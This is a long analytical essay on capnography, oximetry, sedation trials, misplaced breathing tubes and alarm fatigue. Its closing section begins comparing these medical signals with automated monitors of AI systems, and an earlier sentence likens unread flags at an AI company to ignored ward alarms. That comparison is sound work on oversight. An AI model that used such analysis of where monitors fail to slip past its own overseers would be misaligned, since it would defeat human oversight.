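In a 2008 emergency department trial, summarised by NEJM Clinician, researchers gave propofol to 110 people, about half on extra oxygen and half on room air. Among those on extra oxygen, 10 developed low oxygen and another 20 had abnormal carbon dioxide readings without low oxygen. On room air, the numbers were 15 and 7. The capnograph was therefore the only monitor to show a problem in two thirds of the affected patients on extra oxygen and about a third of those on room air. The doctors recognised failing breathing in 23 of the 25 patients whose oxygen fell but in only 1 of the 27 with abnormal carbon dioxide alone, so their judgement evidently followed the oximeter. It is less clear whether they needed to find those 27 patients, since none of them went on to develop low oxygen.

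### What staff noticed and what the capnograph recorded

In the best-known estimate, Waugh and colleagues concluded from the five studies they reviewed that capnography made the detection of failing breathing 17.6 times more likely. The 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 122.1, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The studies also favour the monitor by design, because Waugh and colleagues accepted only those with a defined end-tidal threshold. Where crossing that threshold counts as an event, the capnograph detects the event by definition, and a nurse watching the patient's chest cannot match it. Brady and colleagues add that many of the studies involved deep sedation, combinations of drugs and routine extra oxygen, conditions in which the oximeter is slowest.

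A 2006 trial by Lightdale and colleagues allows a more direct comparison because nurses and a capnograph monitored the same patients. Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form* (2018) appraises the trial in detail. The patients were 163 children and teenagers having endoscopies under moderate sedation in Boston. Independent observers watched the capnograph, which the endoscopy staff could not see. It showed more than 15 seconds of hypoventilation in 58% of the patients, or about 95. The nurses recorded poor ventilation in five procedures and apnoea in none.

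A nurse who is helping with an endoscopy may notice a pause in breathing and not write it down, so the records probably understate what the nurses saw. But 29 patients had an oxygen saturation below 95% for more than five seconds, so five entries is still a low count. As a predictor of low oxygen, the capnograph gave too many warnings. It showed hypoventilation in about three times as many patients as later developed low oxygen, although early treatment must account for some of the difference.

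*Capnography During Sedation* describes an endoscopy study in adults with a similar result. The capnograph recorded 54 events, each defined as a pause in breathing of at least 30 seconds or a total of 30 seconds without breathing in any 45-second period. Staff noticed none of them by looking at the patient. Half led to an oxygen saturation below 90%, which the oximeter showed.

Some patients' oxygen levels fall without the capnograph showing a problem. BestBETs lists a 2006 American study of 60 emergency procedures in which the treating team could not see the trace. Carbon dioxide changed first in 14 of 20 breathing events, but in 3 of 19 episodes of low saturation it never became abnormal. The study was small and stopped early. In a much larger trial of long endoscopies, Qadeer and colleagues found in 2009 that 35% of low-oxygen events occurred while ventilation was completely normal. Blood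 can pass through collapsed parts of the lung without picking up oxygen even when the patient is breathing well, and capnographs detect this poorly.

In one study, a person listening to the patient's breathing usually detected trouble before the electronic monitors did. Boriosi, Zhao and colleagues followed 104 sedations of children in which staff could use a stethoscope taped over the windpipe, a capnograph and an oximeter. The stethoscope gave the first sign in 25 of 39 adverse events, the capnograph in 7 and the oximeter in 6. Listening worked best for a blocked throat, while the two electronic monitors did better with hypoventilation. The comparison was uneven because staff chose which devices to attach. Still, it suggests that the endoscopy nurses in Boston may have missed so much because they seldom looked, rather than because trained people cannot recognise failing breathing. An endoscopy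 nurse glances at the chest between other tasks, whereas a person listening to every breath has nearly complete coverage.

### How much warning the capnograph gives

In *Does end tidal CO2 monitoring during emergency department procedural sedation and analgesia*, Deitch, Miner and colleagues (2010) recorded carbon dioxide and blood oxygen every five seconds in 132 adults who received propofol and extra oxygen. The median time from the first abnormal carbon dioxide reading to low oxygen was 60 seconds (range 5 to 240). In the adult endoscopy study with 54 events, the average was about 46 seconds (range 15 to 120).

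Lightdale and colleagues reported a much longer average warning of 3.4 minutes, but they counted from the first hypoventilation on the capnograph, and more than half of their patients hypoventilated at some point. A child might therefore have breathed poorly for 20 seconds, recovered, and lost oxygen three minutes later in a separate episode. About a minute is a safer estimate for adults, and an alarm that waits for 15 seconds of abnormal breathing uses up a quarter of it. The rest is usually enough time to lift the patient's chin, turn up the oxygen or hold back the next dose, but the patient with five seconds' warning did not have enough time.

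When patients breathe room air, a capnograph can detect a problem no earlier than an oximeter, or even later. Brady and colleagues cite an emergency department study of adults breathing room air in which the oximeter showed low oxygen well before the capnograph showed any change.

### Trials in which early warning reduced low oxygen

In Lightdale's trial, observers watching a capnograph signalled the nurse after 15 seconds of hypoventilation in one group of children, but only after 60 seconds of flat trace in the control group. The nurse then repositioned the child's head or encouraged deep breaths. Oxygen levels fell in 11% of the early-signal group and 24% of the control group. Because the observers also used a capnograph for the control group, the trial may understate the benefit of capnography over having none.

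Qadeer and colleagues tested capnograph alerts in 263 patients having long examinations of the bile ducts and pancreas under an opioid and a benzodiazepine (the drug family that includes midazolam). An observer told the team about abnormal traces in one group but not the other. According to *Preparation, sedation, and monitoring* (2010), a commentary on the trial, 46% of patients developed low oxygen with the prompts and 69% without. Oxygen fell again after treatment in 18% with the prompts and 38% without, and severe episodes occurred in 15% and 31%. The commentary points out that the trial needed a person whose only job was to watch the capnograph, and that routine use would require an automatic alarm and training for the endoscopy team.

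Deitch and colleagues hid the capnograph from the doctors in one group and let them see it in the other. Low oxygen (a saturation below 93%) occurred in 27 of 64 patients (42%) when the capnograph was hidden and in 17 of 68 (25%) when it was visible. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1 to 33 percentage points, so the true benefit could be very small.

A second *Critical Review Form* (2018) from Washington University in St. Louis gives counts that make it possible to follow the warnings in each group:

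| | Capnograph hidden | Capnograph visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 64 | 68 |
| Abnormal carbon dioxide | 37 | 39 |
| Of these, went on to low oxygen | 27 (73%) | 17 (44%) |
| Doctors intervened | 14 | 24 |

Warnings were equally common in the two groups, but fewer of them led to low oxygen when doctors could see them, as expected if early warnings are useful. The number of extra treatments fits this explanation less well. Doctors who could see the monitor treated only about nine more patients than they would have at the other group's rate, yet about twelve fewer patients had low oxygen. Earlier treatment may have worked better, or chance may have enlarged the effect.

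The same counts show a problem in measuring how well monitors work. Deitch and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 64% for predicting low oxygen. The 64% treats every warning not followed by low oxygen as a false alarm, including those where the doctor acted and prevented it. With the capnograph hidden, specificity was 73%. When people prevent the problems a monitor warns about, fewer of its warnings are counted as correct, and anyone who judges it by that count will undervalue it.

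*Capnographic monitoring reduces the incidence of arterial oxygen desaturation and hypoxemia* (Beitz, Riphaus and colleagues, 2012), a German trial, comes closest to comparing clinicians with and without the monitor. It randomised 760 patients having colonoscopies under propofol. Staff in both groups responded to any apnoea or altered breathing they detected, by whatever means they had. Oxygen saturation fell below 90% in 19.8% of patients without capnography and 12.5% with it, a difference of about one patient for every 14 monitored. It fell to 85% or lower in 7.8% of patients without capnography and 3.7% with it. Another colonoscopy trial, *Kapnographie zur Überwachung der Propofol-basierten Sedierung während Endoskopien*, enrolled 533 patients at two sites and found low oxygen in 32% without capnography and 18% with it.

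Two Chinese trials tested capnography in patients who lose oxygen easily. *The effect of capnography on the incidence of hypoxia during sedation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied 225 mildly obese adults, and *Capnography monitoring reduces incidence of hypoxia in older patients undergoing gastrointestinal endoscopy* (Lian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,777 people aged 65 to 79 at three hospitals. All patients received propofol, an opioid and extra oxygen. With capnography, the rate of low oxygen fell from 30.1% to 13.4% in the obese patients and from 19% to 12% in the older ones. The rate of severe episodes fell from 14.2% to 5.4% in the obese patients and from 2% to 1% in the older ones, though chance could explain the difference in the older patients.

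In both trials, mild dips in blood oxygen to between 90% and 95% were more common with capnography, but this probably isn't a sign of harm. If each patient is counted once, at the lowest level reached, 36% of the older patients fell below 95% both with and without capnography. Early treatment didn't prevent these falls, but it stopped more of them before they reached 90%.

Wang and colleagues also recorded that staff intervened in 96 of 112 patients with capnography and 34 of 113 without it. With capnography, staff treated 62 more patients, and 19 fewer developed low oxygen. Turning up the oxygen was enough for 47 of the 96, but for only 1 of the 34 treated without capnography, whose saturation had already fallen. Most of the others in that late group needed a chin lift or jaw thrust to open the throat. Wang and colleagues suggest that a partly closed airway can close completely while treatment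 is delayed, after which more oxygen no longer helps.

These two trials do not show how a capnograph compares with an attentive clinician. In the control groups, staff without capnography started treatment when saturation fell below 90%. This was also the definition of low oxygen, so patients already counted as failures before treatment began. Any earlier signal, including an oximeter alarm set at 94%, would have looked good by comparison.

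### Trials in which it made no difference

Brady and colleagues randomised 190 patients having minor oral surgery in Cork to monitoring with or without capnography. The patients were sedated with midazolam alone and breathed room air. In the capnography group, a researcher watched the capnograph and told patients to take a breath when it looked abnormal. Capnography led the researcher and staff to prompt more patients (54, compared with 38 without it). But oxygen saturation fell to 94% or lower in 34.4% of patients with capnography and 39.2% without. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.45 to 1.47, which does not rule out a worthwhile benefit or a modest harm. Brady and colleagues think many of the abnormal traces were brief changes that would have passed without intervention.

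*Capnographic monitoring using a novel mainstream system during endoscopic ultrasound* (Takimoto, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2025) is harder to dismiss because it covered the same kind of procedure as Qadeer's trial. The trial randomised 250 patients at a Tokyo hospital. Staff in both groups acted when oxygen saturation fell below 92%, and in the capnography group they also acted after 15 seconds without breathing. Saturation fell below 90% in 26.4% of patients with capnography and 29.6% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

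The new sensor, built into the mouthpiece, gave readings throughout every procedure, so equipment failure cannot explain this result. It had been a plausible explanation in a 2016 trial by Klare and colleagues, where low oxygen occurred in 38.0% of patients with capnography and 44.4% without. That difference became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded patients whose capnograph had malfunctioned. This exclusion removed patients from only one group, so the remaining comparison was no longer properly randomised.

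A better explanation is that the trigger was wrong. From the hidden recordings in their control group, Takimoto and colleagues calculate that apnoea had a "susceptibility", by which they seem to mean sensitivity, of 49% as a warning of low oxygen. If so, about half the patients whose oxygen fell had not stopped breathing for 15 seconds beforehand, and an alert triggered only by such a pause could not have helped them. Their breathing may have become slower or shallower first. The alerts also barely changed treatment, with 61.6% of the capnography group receiving oxygen and 58.4% of the control group.

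Capnography does not always help under deep sedation either. NEJM Journal Watch reports a Dutch trial of 427 healthy women having minor gynaecological procedures under deep propofol sedation. Low oxygen occurred in 26% with capnography and 25% without it. Brady and colleagues mention a gynaecological trial, probably this one, whose patients did not routinely receive extra oxygen. In the United States, Cleveland Clinic's *Capnography Fails to Improve Hypoxemia Detection in Routine GI Procedures* describes a trial in healthy adults under moderate sedation that also found no difference.

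Lin, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Capnography monitoring the hypoventilation during the induction of bronchoscopic sedation*, used the monitor to decide when to start passing a camera into patients' lungs. They studied 114 patients. In one group, the doctor started as soon as the capnograph showed hypoventilation. In the other, the doctor waited until the patient was drowsy enough on a standard scale. Three quarters of the patients in the drowsiness group had already hypoventilated by then, on average about a minute and a half earlier. Similar shares of the two groups had at least one episode of low oxygen, 47.3% with capnography and 49.2% without. However, only 1 patient in the capnography group had episodes in more than one stage of the procedure, compared with 11 in the drowsiness group. This difference needs confirmation, because the researchers had planned the size of the trial around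 low oxygen during the start of sedation, where they found only two cases.

### What separates the positive trials from the null ones

The next table lists the trials that used capnography as a warning and reported how staff without it decided to act. The trials define low oxygen differently, so the percentages are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Trial | Patients and sedation | What prompted staff without the trace | Low oxygen without | Low oxygen with |
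|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lightdale and colleagues | Healthy children, moderate | Signal after 60 seconds of flat trace | 24% | 11% |
| Beitz and colleagues | Colonoscopy, propofol | Any breathing problem they detected | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mildly obese, propofol | Saturation below 90% | 30.1% | 13.4% |
| Lian and colleagues | Aged 65 to 79, propofol | Saturation below 90% | 19% | 12% |
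| Brady and colleagues | Healthy, midazolam alone | Saturation of 94% or lower | 39.2% | 34.4% |
| Takimoto and colleagues | Mostly healthy, no propofol | Saturation below 92% | 29.6% | 26.4% |

Extra oxygen is the best-fitting explanation for the trials' mixed results. Deitch, Wang and Lian gave it to everyone and found that capnography helped. Brady and Takimoto gave it only as a treatment and found no benefit, and the Dutch trial probably belongs with them. This pattern fits the physiology, because on room air the oximeter responds almost as soon as the capnograph. Qadeer's trial is an exception, because capnography helped a great deal even though oxygen was given as a treatment. In that trial, 67% of patients needed oxygen without the prompts and 52% with them.

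Patient risk may explain that exception. Qadeer's patients were having long procedures and had low oxygen more than twice as often as Takimoto's. The obese and older patients in China also had small oxygen reserves. But the Boston children benefited despite being healthy, and low oxygen was common enough in the trials that found no benefit for capnography to have had many episodes to prevent. Depth of sedation explains the results less well, since capnography helped the moderately sedated Boston children but not the deeply sedated Dutch women.

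A warning also helps only if the response to it works. Turning up the oxygen rescued many of Wang's patients because their throats were still partly open. In Cork the extra response was a spoken reminder to breathe, and the patients who received it may have been about to breathe anyway. The rule for when control staff act matters too, though less than one might expect. Brady's control staff, like Wang's, acted only once the patient met the definition of low oxygen, yet capnography showed no advantage in Brady's study.

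These conditions overlap too much for the trials to separate their effects. Patients under propofol tend to be more deeply sedated, receive extra oxygen and have an anaesthetist at hand. A trial that randomised the same patients to oxygen or air, and then to a visible or hidden capnograph, would settle more than another trial of the usual kind. Until then, the most defensible conclusion is that capnography prevents low oxygen when extra oxygen conceals the breathing problem, the patient has little reserve, and staff respond at once to lesser changes in breathing as well as to a complete stop.

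Recent reviews reach a similar position. *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, from April 2026, cites a pooled analysis of nine trials with 3,088 patients, in which the odds ratio for low oxygen with capnography was 0.61. That would reduce a rate of 30% to about 21%. The review finds no case for making capnography compulsory in moderate sedation. Bonura, Soriani and colleagues (2026), in *Sedation in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, see the benefit mainly in high-risk patients and caution that better monitor readings do not necessarily mean better patient outcomes.

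That caution applies to all the positive trials. Nobody in Lightdale's trial needed a ventilation bag or a drug to reverse the sedation, and Wang and colleagues recorded no deaths, brain injuries or unplanned admissions in either group. Such harms are too rare to measure in trials of this size, and were also difficult to measure in a far larger trial of pulse oximetry. The closest evidence on these harms comes from an analysis of 13 trials, in which capnography roughly halved the odds that a patient would need help with breathing (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.23 to 0.95).

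Acting early can also cause problems. Conway and colleagues note that many episodes of weak breathing end on their own, and that a clinician who rouses the patient for each one may leave them too awake for the procedure. Brady and colleagues cite a colonoscopy study in which patients monitored with capnography reported more discomfort, possibly for this reason.

### Breathing problems that nobody sees on the ward

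Someone is in the room during a procedure, but after surgery, patients on opioids lie in ordinary wards where a nurse checks their breathing and oxygen every few hours. In PRODIGY, an observational study of this problem, researchers monitored such patients continuously with capnographs and oximeters and hid the readings from the staff. The analysis covered 1,335 patients at 16 sites in seven countries, according to *Opioid-induced respiratory depression increases hospital costs and length of stay*.

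*Incidence of postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression episodes in patients on room air* (Doufas, Laporta and colleagues, 2023) examined 202 of the surgical patients, from two American hospitals, who were monitored for a median of 24 hours. An episode was either more than 30 seconds without a breath or at least three minutes with a very slow breathing rate, an oxygen saturation of 85% or lower, or an extreme carbon dioxide reading. Experts reviewed each possible episode to remove false ones. At least one episode occurred in 54% of patients who stayed on room air, 60% of those on oxygen for part of the time and 63% of those on it throughout.

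Across the three groups, 110 patients (54%) had at least one long pause in breathing but only 20 (10%) had an episode of low saturation, so the two monitors would have flagged very different numbers of patients. Oxygen hid some of the pauses. It may also have caused others, because it dampens the sensors in the neck that drive breathing. Pauses were 2.7 times as frequent while patients were receiving oxygen (95% interval 1.4 to 5.1). Sicker patients are more likely to be on oxygen, but the result held among the 88 who spent time both with and without it.

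Occasional checks will rarely catch events this short. A nurse who checks every four hours will almost never arrive during a 30-second pause in breathing, and if she wakes the patient to take readings, she ends the pause. Doufas and colleagues cite evidence that spot checks of oxygen saturation can miss up to 90% of episodes of low oxygen. Better judgement at the bedside would not fix this, because the problem is how rarely patients are checked.

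The hidden episodes may not all have needed action. More than half the patients had one, while deaths and lasting injuries from opioids after surgery are rare, so nearly all the episodes must have ended harmlessly. Because the staff never saw the readings, the study cannot show whether a visible monitor would have prevented any of the harm. Patients on continuous oxygen who had any episodes had a median of eight each. A nurse with several such patients would face dozens of alarms a day, almost all for pauses that end without help. Staff could stop responding to such frequent alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue, and this could cancel out the monitor's advantage.

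## Why a working monitor can still fail to protect the patient

A working capnograph cannot protect the patient if it is in a cupboard or if nobody looks at the screen. If somebody does notice a warning, it helps only if they believe it and respond correctly. British hospitals have studied these failures closely through national audits of airway accidents and coroners' inquests into unexpected deaths.

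### Patients with no monitor attached

The Fourth National Audit Project (NAP4) asked every National Health Service hospital in the UK to report serious airway complications for a year from September 2008. An expert panel reviewed each case and judged what had contributed to it. *Major complications of airway management in the UK* (Cook, Woodall and colleagues, 2011) describes the results from outside the operating theatre. Of 184 qualifying cases, 133 happened during anaesthesia, 36 in intensive care and 15 in emergency departments.

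The intensive care cases had by far the worst outcomes. Twenty-two of the 36 patients (61%) died or had lasting brain damage, compared with 14% in the anaesthesia cases. The panel judged that failure to use capnography probably contributed to 17 of those 22 outcomes (77%). The paper also gives this share as 74% and 82%, apparently for slightly different groups of cases.

In most of these patients, the tube went in correctly and later came out. Cook and colleagues list 14 displaced tubes and four in the gullet, a total of 18 for 17 patients, so one patient may appear twice. Tubes slipped when staff turned the patient, cleared the airway by suction, or lightened the sedation and the patient woke coughing. A check at intubation could not have caught these displacements. The Orlando study offered only two patients as evidence for continuous checking over a single check, and these 14 cases make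 that argument much stronger.

The audit cannot show how many lives capnographs would have saved. Surveys at the time found that intensive care units used them less than even the most modest recommendations required, and if few patients have a capnograph, most deaths will occur without one even if the device is useless. The panel's judgement therefore depends on how a capnograph works. Its members knew where each tube had ended up, and a tube outside the airway soon stops giving a trace. The audit also could not count patients whose capnograph revealed a displaced tube in time, because they came to no harm and nobody reported them. Only about half of intensive care units had their own reporter, and the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP4 Report and findings of the 4th National Audit Project* estimates that the project may have found as few as one in four relevant cases.

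Practice has improved since NAP4. *Airway management in neonatal intensive care units* reports that almost all British adult units changed how they manage airways after it. Kane, Davies and colleagues (2024) found in *Observed gaps in UK anaesthetic monitoring practice* that British anaesthetists follow monitoring standards well during general anaesthesia but often omit capnography during sedation and while moving patients. The gap is wider elsewhere. *Airway management in critically ill patients*, a 2025 review, cites a study across 29 countries in which clinicians confirmed only 25% of critical care intubations with a waveform.

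### The death of Glenda Logsdail

Glenda Logsdail, a healthy 61-year-old retired radiographer, went into Milton Keynes University Hospital with appendicitis in August 2020. The assistant coroner's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Cummings, 2021) describes what happened in the anaesthetic room. The consultant anaesthetist let a theatre practitioner attempt the intubation as impromptu training. When that failed, he tried himself but put the tube in her gullet. Her oxygen level fell severely within about three minutes. He concluded that she was having a severe allergic reaction (anaphylaxis) and treated her for it. Her heart stopped at 15.00. At 15.11 a second consultant, who had come to help, put a tube in her windpipe. Her heart restarted, but her brain damage was irreversible and she died five days later.

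The team seems to have missed the flat trace rather than seen it and explained it away. Cummings does not record what the trace showed, and found no evidence that anybody looked for one as the patient deteriorated. Yet Joy and Kelly, two anaesthetists who summarised the case for the Association of Anaesthetists, write that capnography was running throughout. The Jersey Evening Post reported that a junior doctor told the inquest she missed the flat reading because she was watching the wrong monitor. Joy and Kelly may be describing the same mistake when they write that one anaesthetist mistook the airway pressure waveform for the carbon dioxide trace. Airway pressure rises and falls with each squeeze of the bag, wherever the tube is.

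Anaphylaxis can explain both falling oxygen and a failing circulation, so nothing the consultant was paying attention to contradicted his diagnosis. Cummings called his certainty "infectious", although he was mild-mannered and dismissed nobody. Several staff could see that the patient was turning blue. One anaesthetist asked on arrival whether the tube was in the right place, then let the question drop. She told the inquest that she had come to help a senior colleague and assumed he would have followed the rules. A different consultant eventually found the error, after losing a minute or two to an irrelevant task somebody gave her.

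In the cases Chrimes and colleagues reviewed, where a breathing tube had been placed in the gullet, someone other than the first operator often found the mistake. However, Logsdail's case suggests that a newcomer's opinion is independent only if she does not start by adopting the first operator's.

### Mistaking another monitor for a capnograph

A similar confusion happened at Royal Darwin Hospital in Australia in March 2022. *Inquest into the death of C Guyula* (Armitage, 2026) describes a 48-year-old woman whose breathing failed soon after an operation. Doctors had to intubate her again in the recovery area, where only some bays had a capnograph. The anaesthetist in charge asked whether capnography was available, and staff pointed to a machine with a white trace. After the tube went in, somebody called out that there was carbon dioxide. A nurse was worried because she could see no mist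 in the tube, and she said aloud that there was none.

The consultant from the original operation then arrived and watched the oxygen saturation drop from about 95%. He recalled that when he asked his colleague whether she was sure of the tube's position, she said she had confirmed carbon dioxide. But he knew that recovery staff seldom had capnographs, so he checked the machine and saw that it was an impedance monitor, which tracks chest movement. He found the tube in the gullet and replaced it about five minutes after it had gone in. Ms Guyula never woke, and she died two weeks after the operation. A later breathing tube had also come out, so those five minutes were not the only cause.

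The impedance monitor was measuring chest rise, one of the signs that can look normal even when the breathing tube is in the gullet. The staff thought they had an independent signal, but the trace could mislead them in the same way as a glance at the chest, even though it looked more objective.

One remedy is to make carbon dioxide traces look the same on every monitor. After the Logsdail inquest, the Safe Anaesthesia Liaison Group (SALG), a British patient safety body, consulted clinicians, regulators and manufacturers. SALG's *Capnography Positioning and Appearance on Monitoring Screens* recommends a white, filled-in graph at the bottom of the screen, with other colours for everything else.

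Few hospitals have adopted this standard. Shepherd, Proc and colleagues (2025), in *A UK‐wide survey evaluation of capnography variation*, collected details of 9,052 capnograph displays from 138 hospitals in late 2024. They found 36 designs, and only 15.3% of the displays met the standard. In 32% of clinical areas, monitors showed another waveform, such as pressure or flow, with the same shape as the carbon dioxide trace. Three quarters of the clinical directors who answered knew about the standard, and hospital staff could have changed more than half of the machines themselves. Only a third of eligible hospitals took part, and the researchers did not measure whether the variety causes errors. They want regulators to make the standard compulsory.

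### "No trace = wrong place"

The Royal College of Anaesthetists launched the slogan "no trace = wrong place" in 2018. Cook (2025), in *Time to retire 'No trace wrong place'*, recalls that it followed coroners' reports on the deaths of two other patients, Sharon Grierson and Peter Saint. The slogan was meant to stop teams from blaming a flat trace on a cardiac arrest when a misplaced tube has caused both.

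NAP4 had recorded this error. It describes six patients in intensive care and emergency departments whose breathing tube was in the gullet without staff realising. Five had no capnograph. The sixth had one, but the team attributed its flat trace to cardiac arrest. Anaesthetists in operating theatres made the same mistake. Some blood still reaches the lungs during chest compressions, so the trace is usually small rather than flat. Cook and colleagues cite two studies of 297 patients in cardiac arrest, 21 of them with the tube in the gullet, in which the waveform identified every tube correctly. However, Katz and Falk found correctly placed tubes with no reading in cardiac arrest, so treating a flat trace as a sign of a misplaced tube will sometimes be wrong.

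The fixed rule can still do better than case-by-case judgement, because one of the two possible mistakes is much more harmful than the other. Suppose that leaving a tube in the gullet does 100 times as much harm as needlessly checking a correctly placed one. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misplaced tube is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. In the earlier cardiac arrest example, a missing trace put that chance at 61%, and good breath sounds brought it down to 19%. A second sign of equal quality would bring it to about 3%, and only a third would take it below 1%. These figures assume that the signs are wrong independently of each other, but air moving in and out of the stomach can imitate several of them at once. A careful calculation therefore gives nearly the same answer as the fixed rule, and a frightened team can follow the rule without doing the calculation.

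The clinician who placed the tube also interprets the monitor, and they are the wrong person to do it because they already believe the tube is in the windpipe. That belief makes other explanations for a flat line seem likelier than they are. Cook warns against checking the chest and the mist before the capnograph, presumably because the clinician will have made up their mind by the time they look at it. A rule also gives junior staff an easier question to ask. "Is the tube in the right place?" calls for a senior doctor's opinion, while anyone can answer "Is there a trace?" by looking at the screen.

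Rules help only people who know them. Logsdail's anaesthetist had never heard of the campaign, and neither had the person who wrote up the hospital's investigation.

The death of Joseph Parker also exposed a gap in the slogan. He was 18 and had taken an overdose when doctors at Southmead Hospital in Bristol intubated him in February 2022. *Joseph Parker*, the coroner's report (Voisin, 2024), records that both doctors said they saw the guide for the tube enter the windpipe on a video screen. Both also remembered seeing two or three carbon dioxide traces. Large volumes of vomit then came up the tube, his oxygen fell and his heart stopped. A consultant arrived, saw no trace, looked with a laryngoscope and found the tube in the gullet. An expert witness doubted that there had ever been a recognisable trace, but confirmed that a tube in the gullet can produce some trace.

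Two or three breaths of carbon dioxide were enough to satisfy the slogan "no trace = wrong place". The Royal College of Anaesthetists has since replaced it with a test for "sustained exhaled carbon dioxide", for which Chrimes and colleagues require seven breaths. According to the college's *Sustained Exhaled CO2*, the new test prompts a check when a trace is fading, low or odd, as well as when it is absent. Cook, who wrote the original campaign, now says that many tubes that go unrecognised in the gullet do give a trace, and that some clinicians had wrongly inferred that any trace meant the tube was in the right place.

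The stricter test can also be wrong. *Right trace wrong place* describes an injured motorcyclist whose trace met all four conditions although the tip of the tube had passed through the front wall of his windpipe into the neck. *Analysis of tracheal intubation in out-of-hospital helicopter emergency medicine* describes the opposite error, in which a crew removed a newborn's tube because they detected no carbon dioxide, although video later showed that it had been in the windpipe. El-Boghdadly and Pandit cite a patient who died after such a removal, but this is weaker evidence because they acknowledge that the report they relied on has little detail. None of these cases justifies ignoring a flat carbon dioxide trace.

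It is unknown whether either rule has reduced deaths. NAP4 received four reports of breathing tubes placed in the gullet during anaesthesia without staff noticing, and a later audit, NAP7, received six. The audits collected different kinds of case, so the higher number does not show that the rate rose, but there is no sign that the problem has gone away. *Airway and respiratory complications during anaesthesia* reports that failure to interpret capnography correctly was a recurring theme in those six cases.

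### When most alarms are false

A team can treat every flat trace after intubation as an emergency because flat traces are uncommon and often mean real danger. Alarms on wards are common and rarely mean real danger. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and examined 5,070 alarms. They called an alarm actionable if it was accurate and the patient needed treatment or a second opinion. By that standard, 99% of the alarms on the ward and 87% of those in intensive care were not actionable.

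Other counts are similar. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports 187 audible alarms per bed per day on five adult intensive care units in San Francisco. The researchers checked more than 12,000 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

In Bonafide's study, nurses responded more slowly as the number of useless alarms from a patient in the previous two hours rose. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but patients with many alarms may also have busier nurses, and the study could not separate the two explanations. It measured responses to alarms that turned out not to matter, because there were too few real emergencies to time.

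A second video study by Bonafide and colleagues, from 2017, suggests that nurses judge which alarms are urgent as well as becoming fatigued by them. Only 50 of 11,745 ward alarms needed action, and the typical response took about ten minutes. Nurses responded in just over one minute to alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm, and in about five and a half minutes to children who had already had an alarm that needed treatment. Ignoring an alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 is often a sensible use of time, but it means that a patient who does need help waits as long as the others. A backlog of unread flags at an AI company would delay the response to a real failure in the same way.

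Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms by making monitors wait before sounding them. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit using delays and clinical context*, watched staff deal with 1,214 alarms over 200 hours. Staff ignored 41% of the alarms, and another 36% led to nothing useful. Most of these ignored or unhelpful alarms were short, so a 14-second delay would have removed half of them and a 19-second delay two thirds. A delay is riskier when the monitor gives less warning. For Deitch's sedated adults, the warning was typically a minute, and a 19-second delay would use up about a third of it.

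Changing the threshold is the other common remedy. Taenzer, Pyke and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of Pulse Oximetry Surveillance on Rescue Events and Intensive Care Unit Transfers*, put continuous oximeters on every patient in an American orthopaedic unit. The alarm reached the nurse only if saturation fell below 80% and stayed there for 15 seconds. This is a very low limit, and it gives up most of the early warning on purpose. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. Two similar units without the system saw no such change. One unit before and after is modest evidence, since the project probably made its nurses more alert in general, but the result is plausible. If staff act on 40% of the alarms from a monitor that detects 95% of emergencies, they reach 38% of those patients in time. If they act on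 90% of the alarms from a monitor that detects 80%, they reach 72%. (Those four percentages are invented.)

### Twenty thousand patients and no fewer complications

The largest test of whether detection improves outcomes was *Randomized evaluation of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients* (Moller and colleagues, 1993), which randomly assigned surgical patients in Denmark to have a pulse oximeter or not in the operating theatre and recovery room. Staff diagnosed low oxygen 19 times as often in patients with the oximeter. Much of that gap must be cases that staff missed in the other group, since there is no reason to think the oximeter caused low oxygen.

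Staff acted on the oximeter readings by giving more oxygen in the recovery room, sending more patients to the ward with oxygen, and more often giving naloxone, which reverses opioids. During surgery, 12 patients with an oximeter showed signs that the heart was short of oxygen, compared with 26 without one. Yet 10% of patients with an oximeter had at least one complication after surgery, compared with 9.4% of those without, and deaths were about equally common in both groups.

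Defenders of monitoring reply that the trial was too small to show whether oximeters prevent rare disasters, which is their purpose. The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose that undetected low oxygen kills 1 surgical patient in 10,000 and that an oximeter prevents half of those deaths. On average, a trial of this size would then have about one such death in the group without oximeters and half a death in the group with them. A trial would need nearly a million patients to have an 80% chance of showing the difference.

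That defence does not work for ordinary complications, which were common enough for the trial to measure. The published percentages give a 95% interval for the difference in complication rates that runs from about 0.2 percentage points in the oximeter's favour to 1.4 points against it. A worthwhile reduction in the overall rate is therefore very unlikely. This part of the result fits the other reading of the trial, that detecting more problems does little by itself. Many of the extra episodes detected were probably brief dips in oxygen that would have passed harmlessly, and many complications of surgery, such as wound infections, have little to do with a few minutes of low oxygen.

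Both readings can be right because they concern different harms. An oximeter detects many events that seldom lead to injury, so even perfect detection leaves the complication rate almost unchanged. A breathing tube left in the oesophagus nearly always kills a patient who cannot breathe unaided, and moving it to the windpipe removes the danger. That is why a large difference in unrecognised misplacements could appear among Silvestri's 153 ambulance patients, while no difference in complications appeared among more than 20,000 surgical patients.

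## What automated monitors of AI systems measure

Exhaled carbon dioxide is a good signal of a misplaced breathing tube because it has four properties:

1. The failure almost always changes it. In Katz and Falk's survey, 17 of the 18 tubes in the gullet gave no reading.
2. It changes quickly, usually within a few breaths.
3. Few other events change it in the same way. Cardiac arrest is the main exception.
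4. It does not depend on what the clinician believes. A doctor who is certain that the tube is in the windpipe gets the same trace as one who has doubts.

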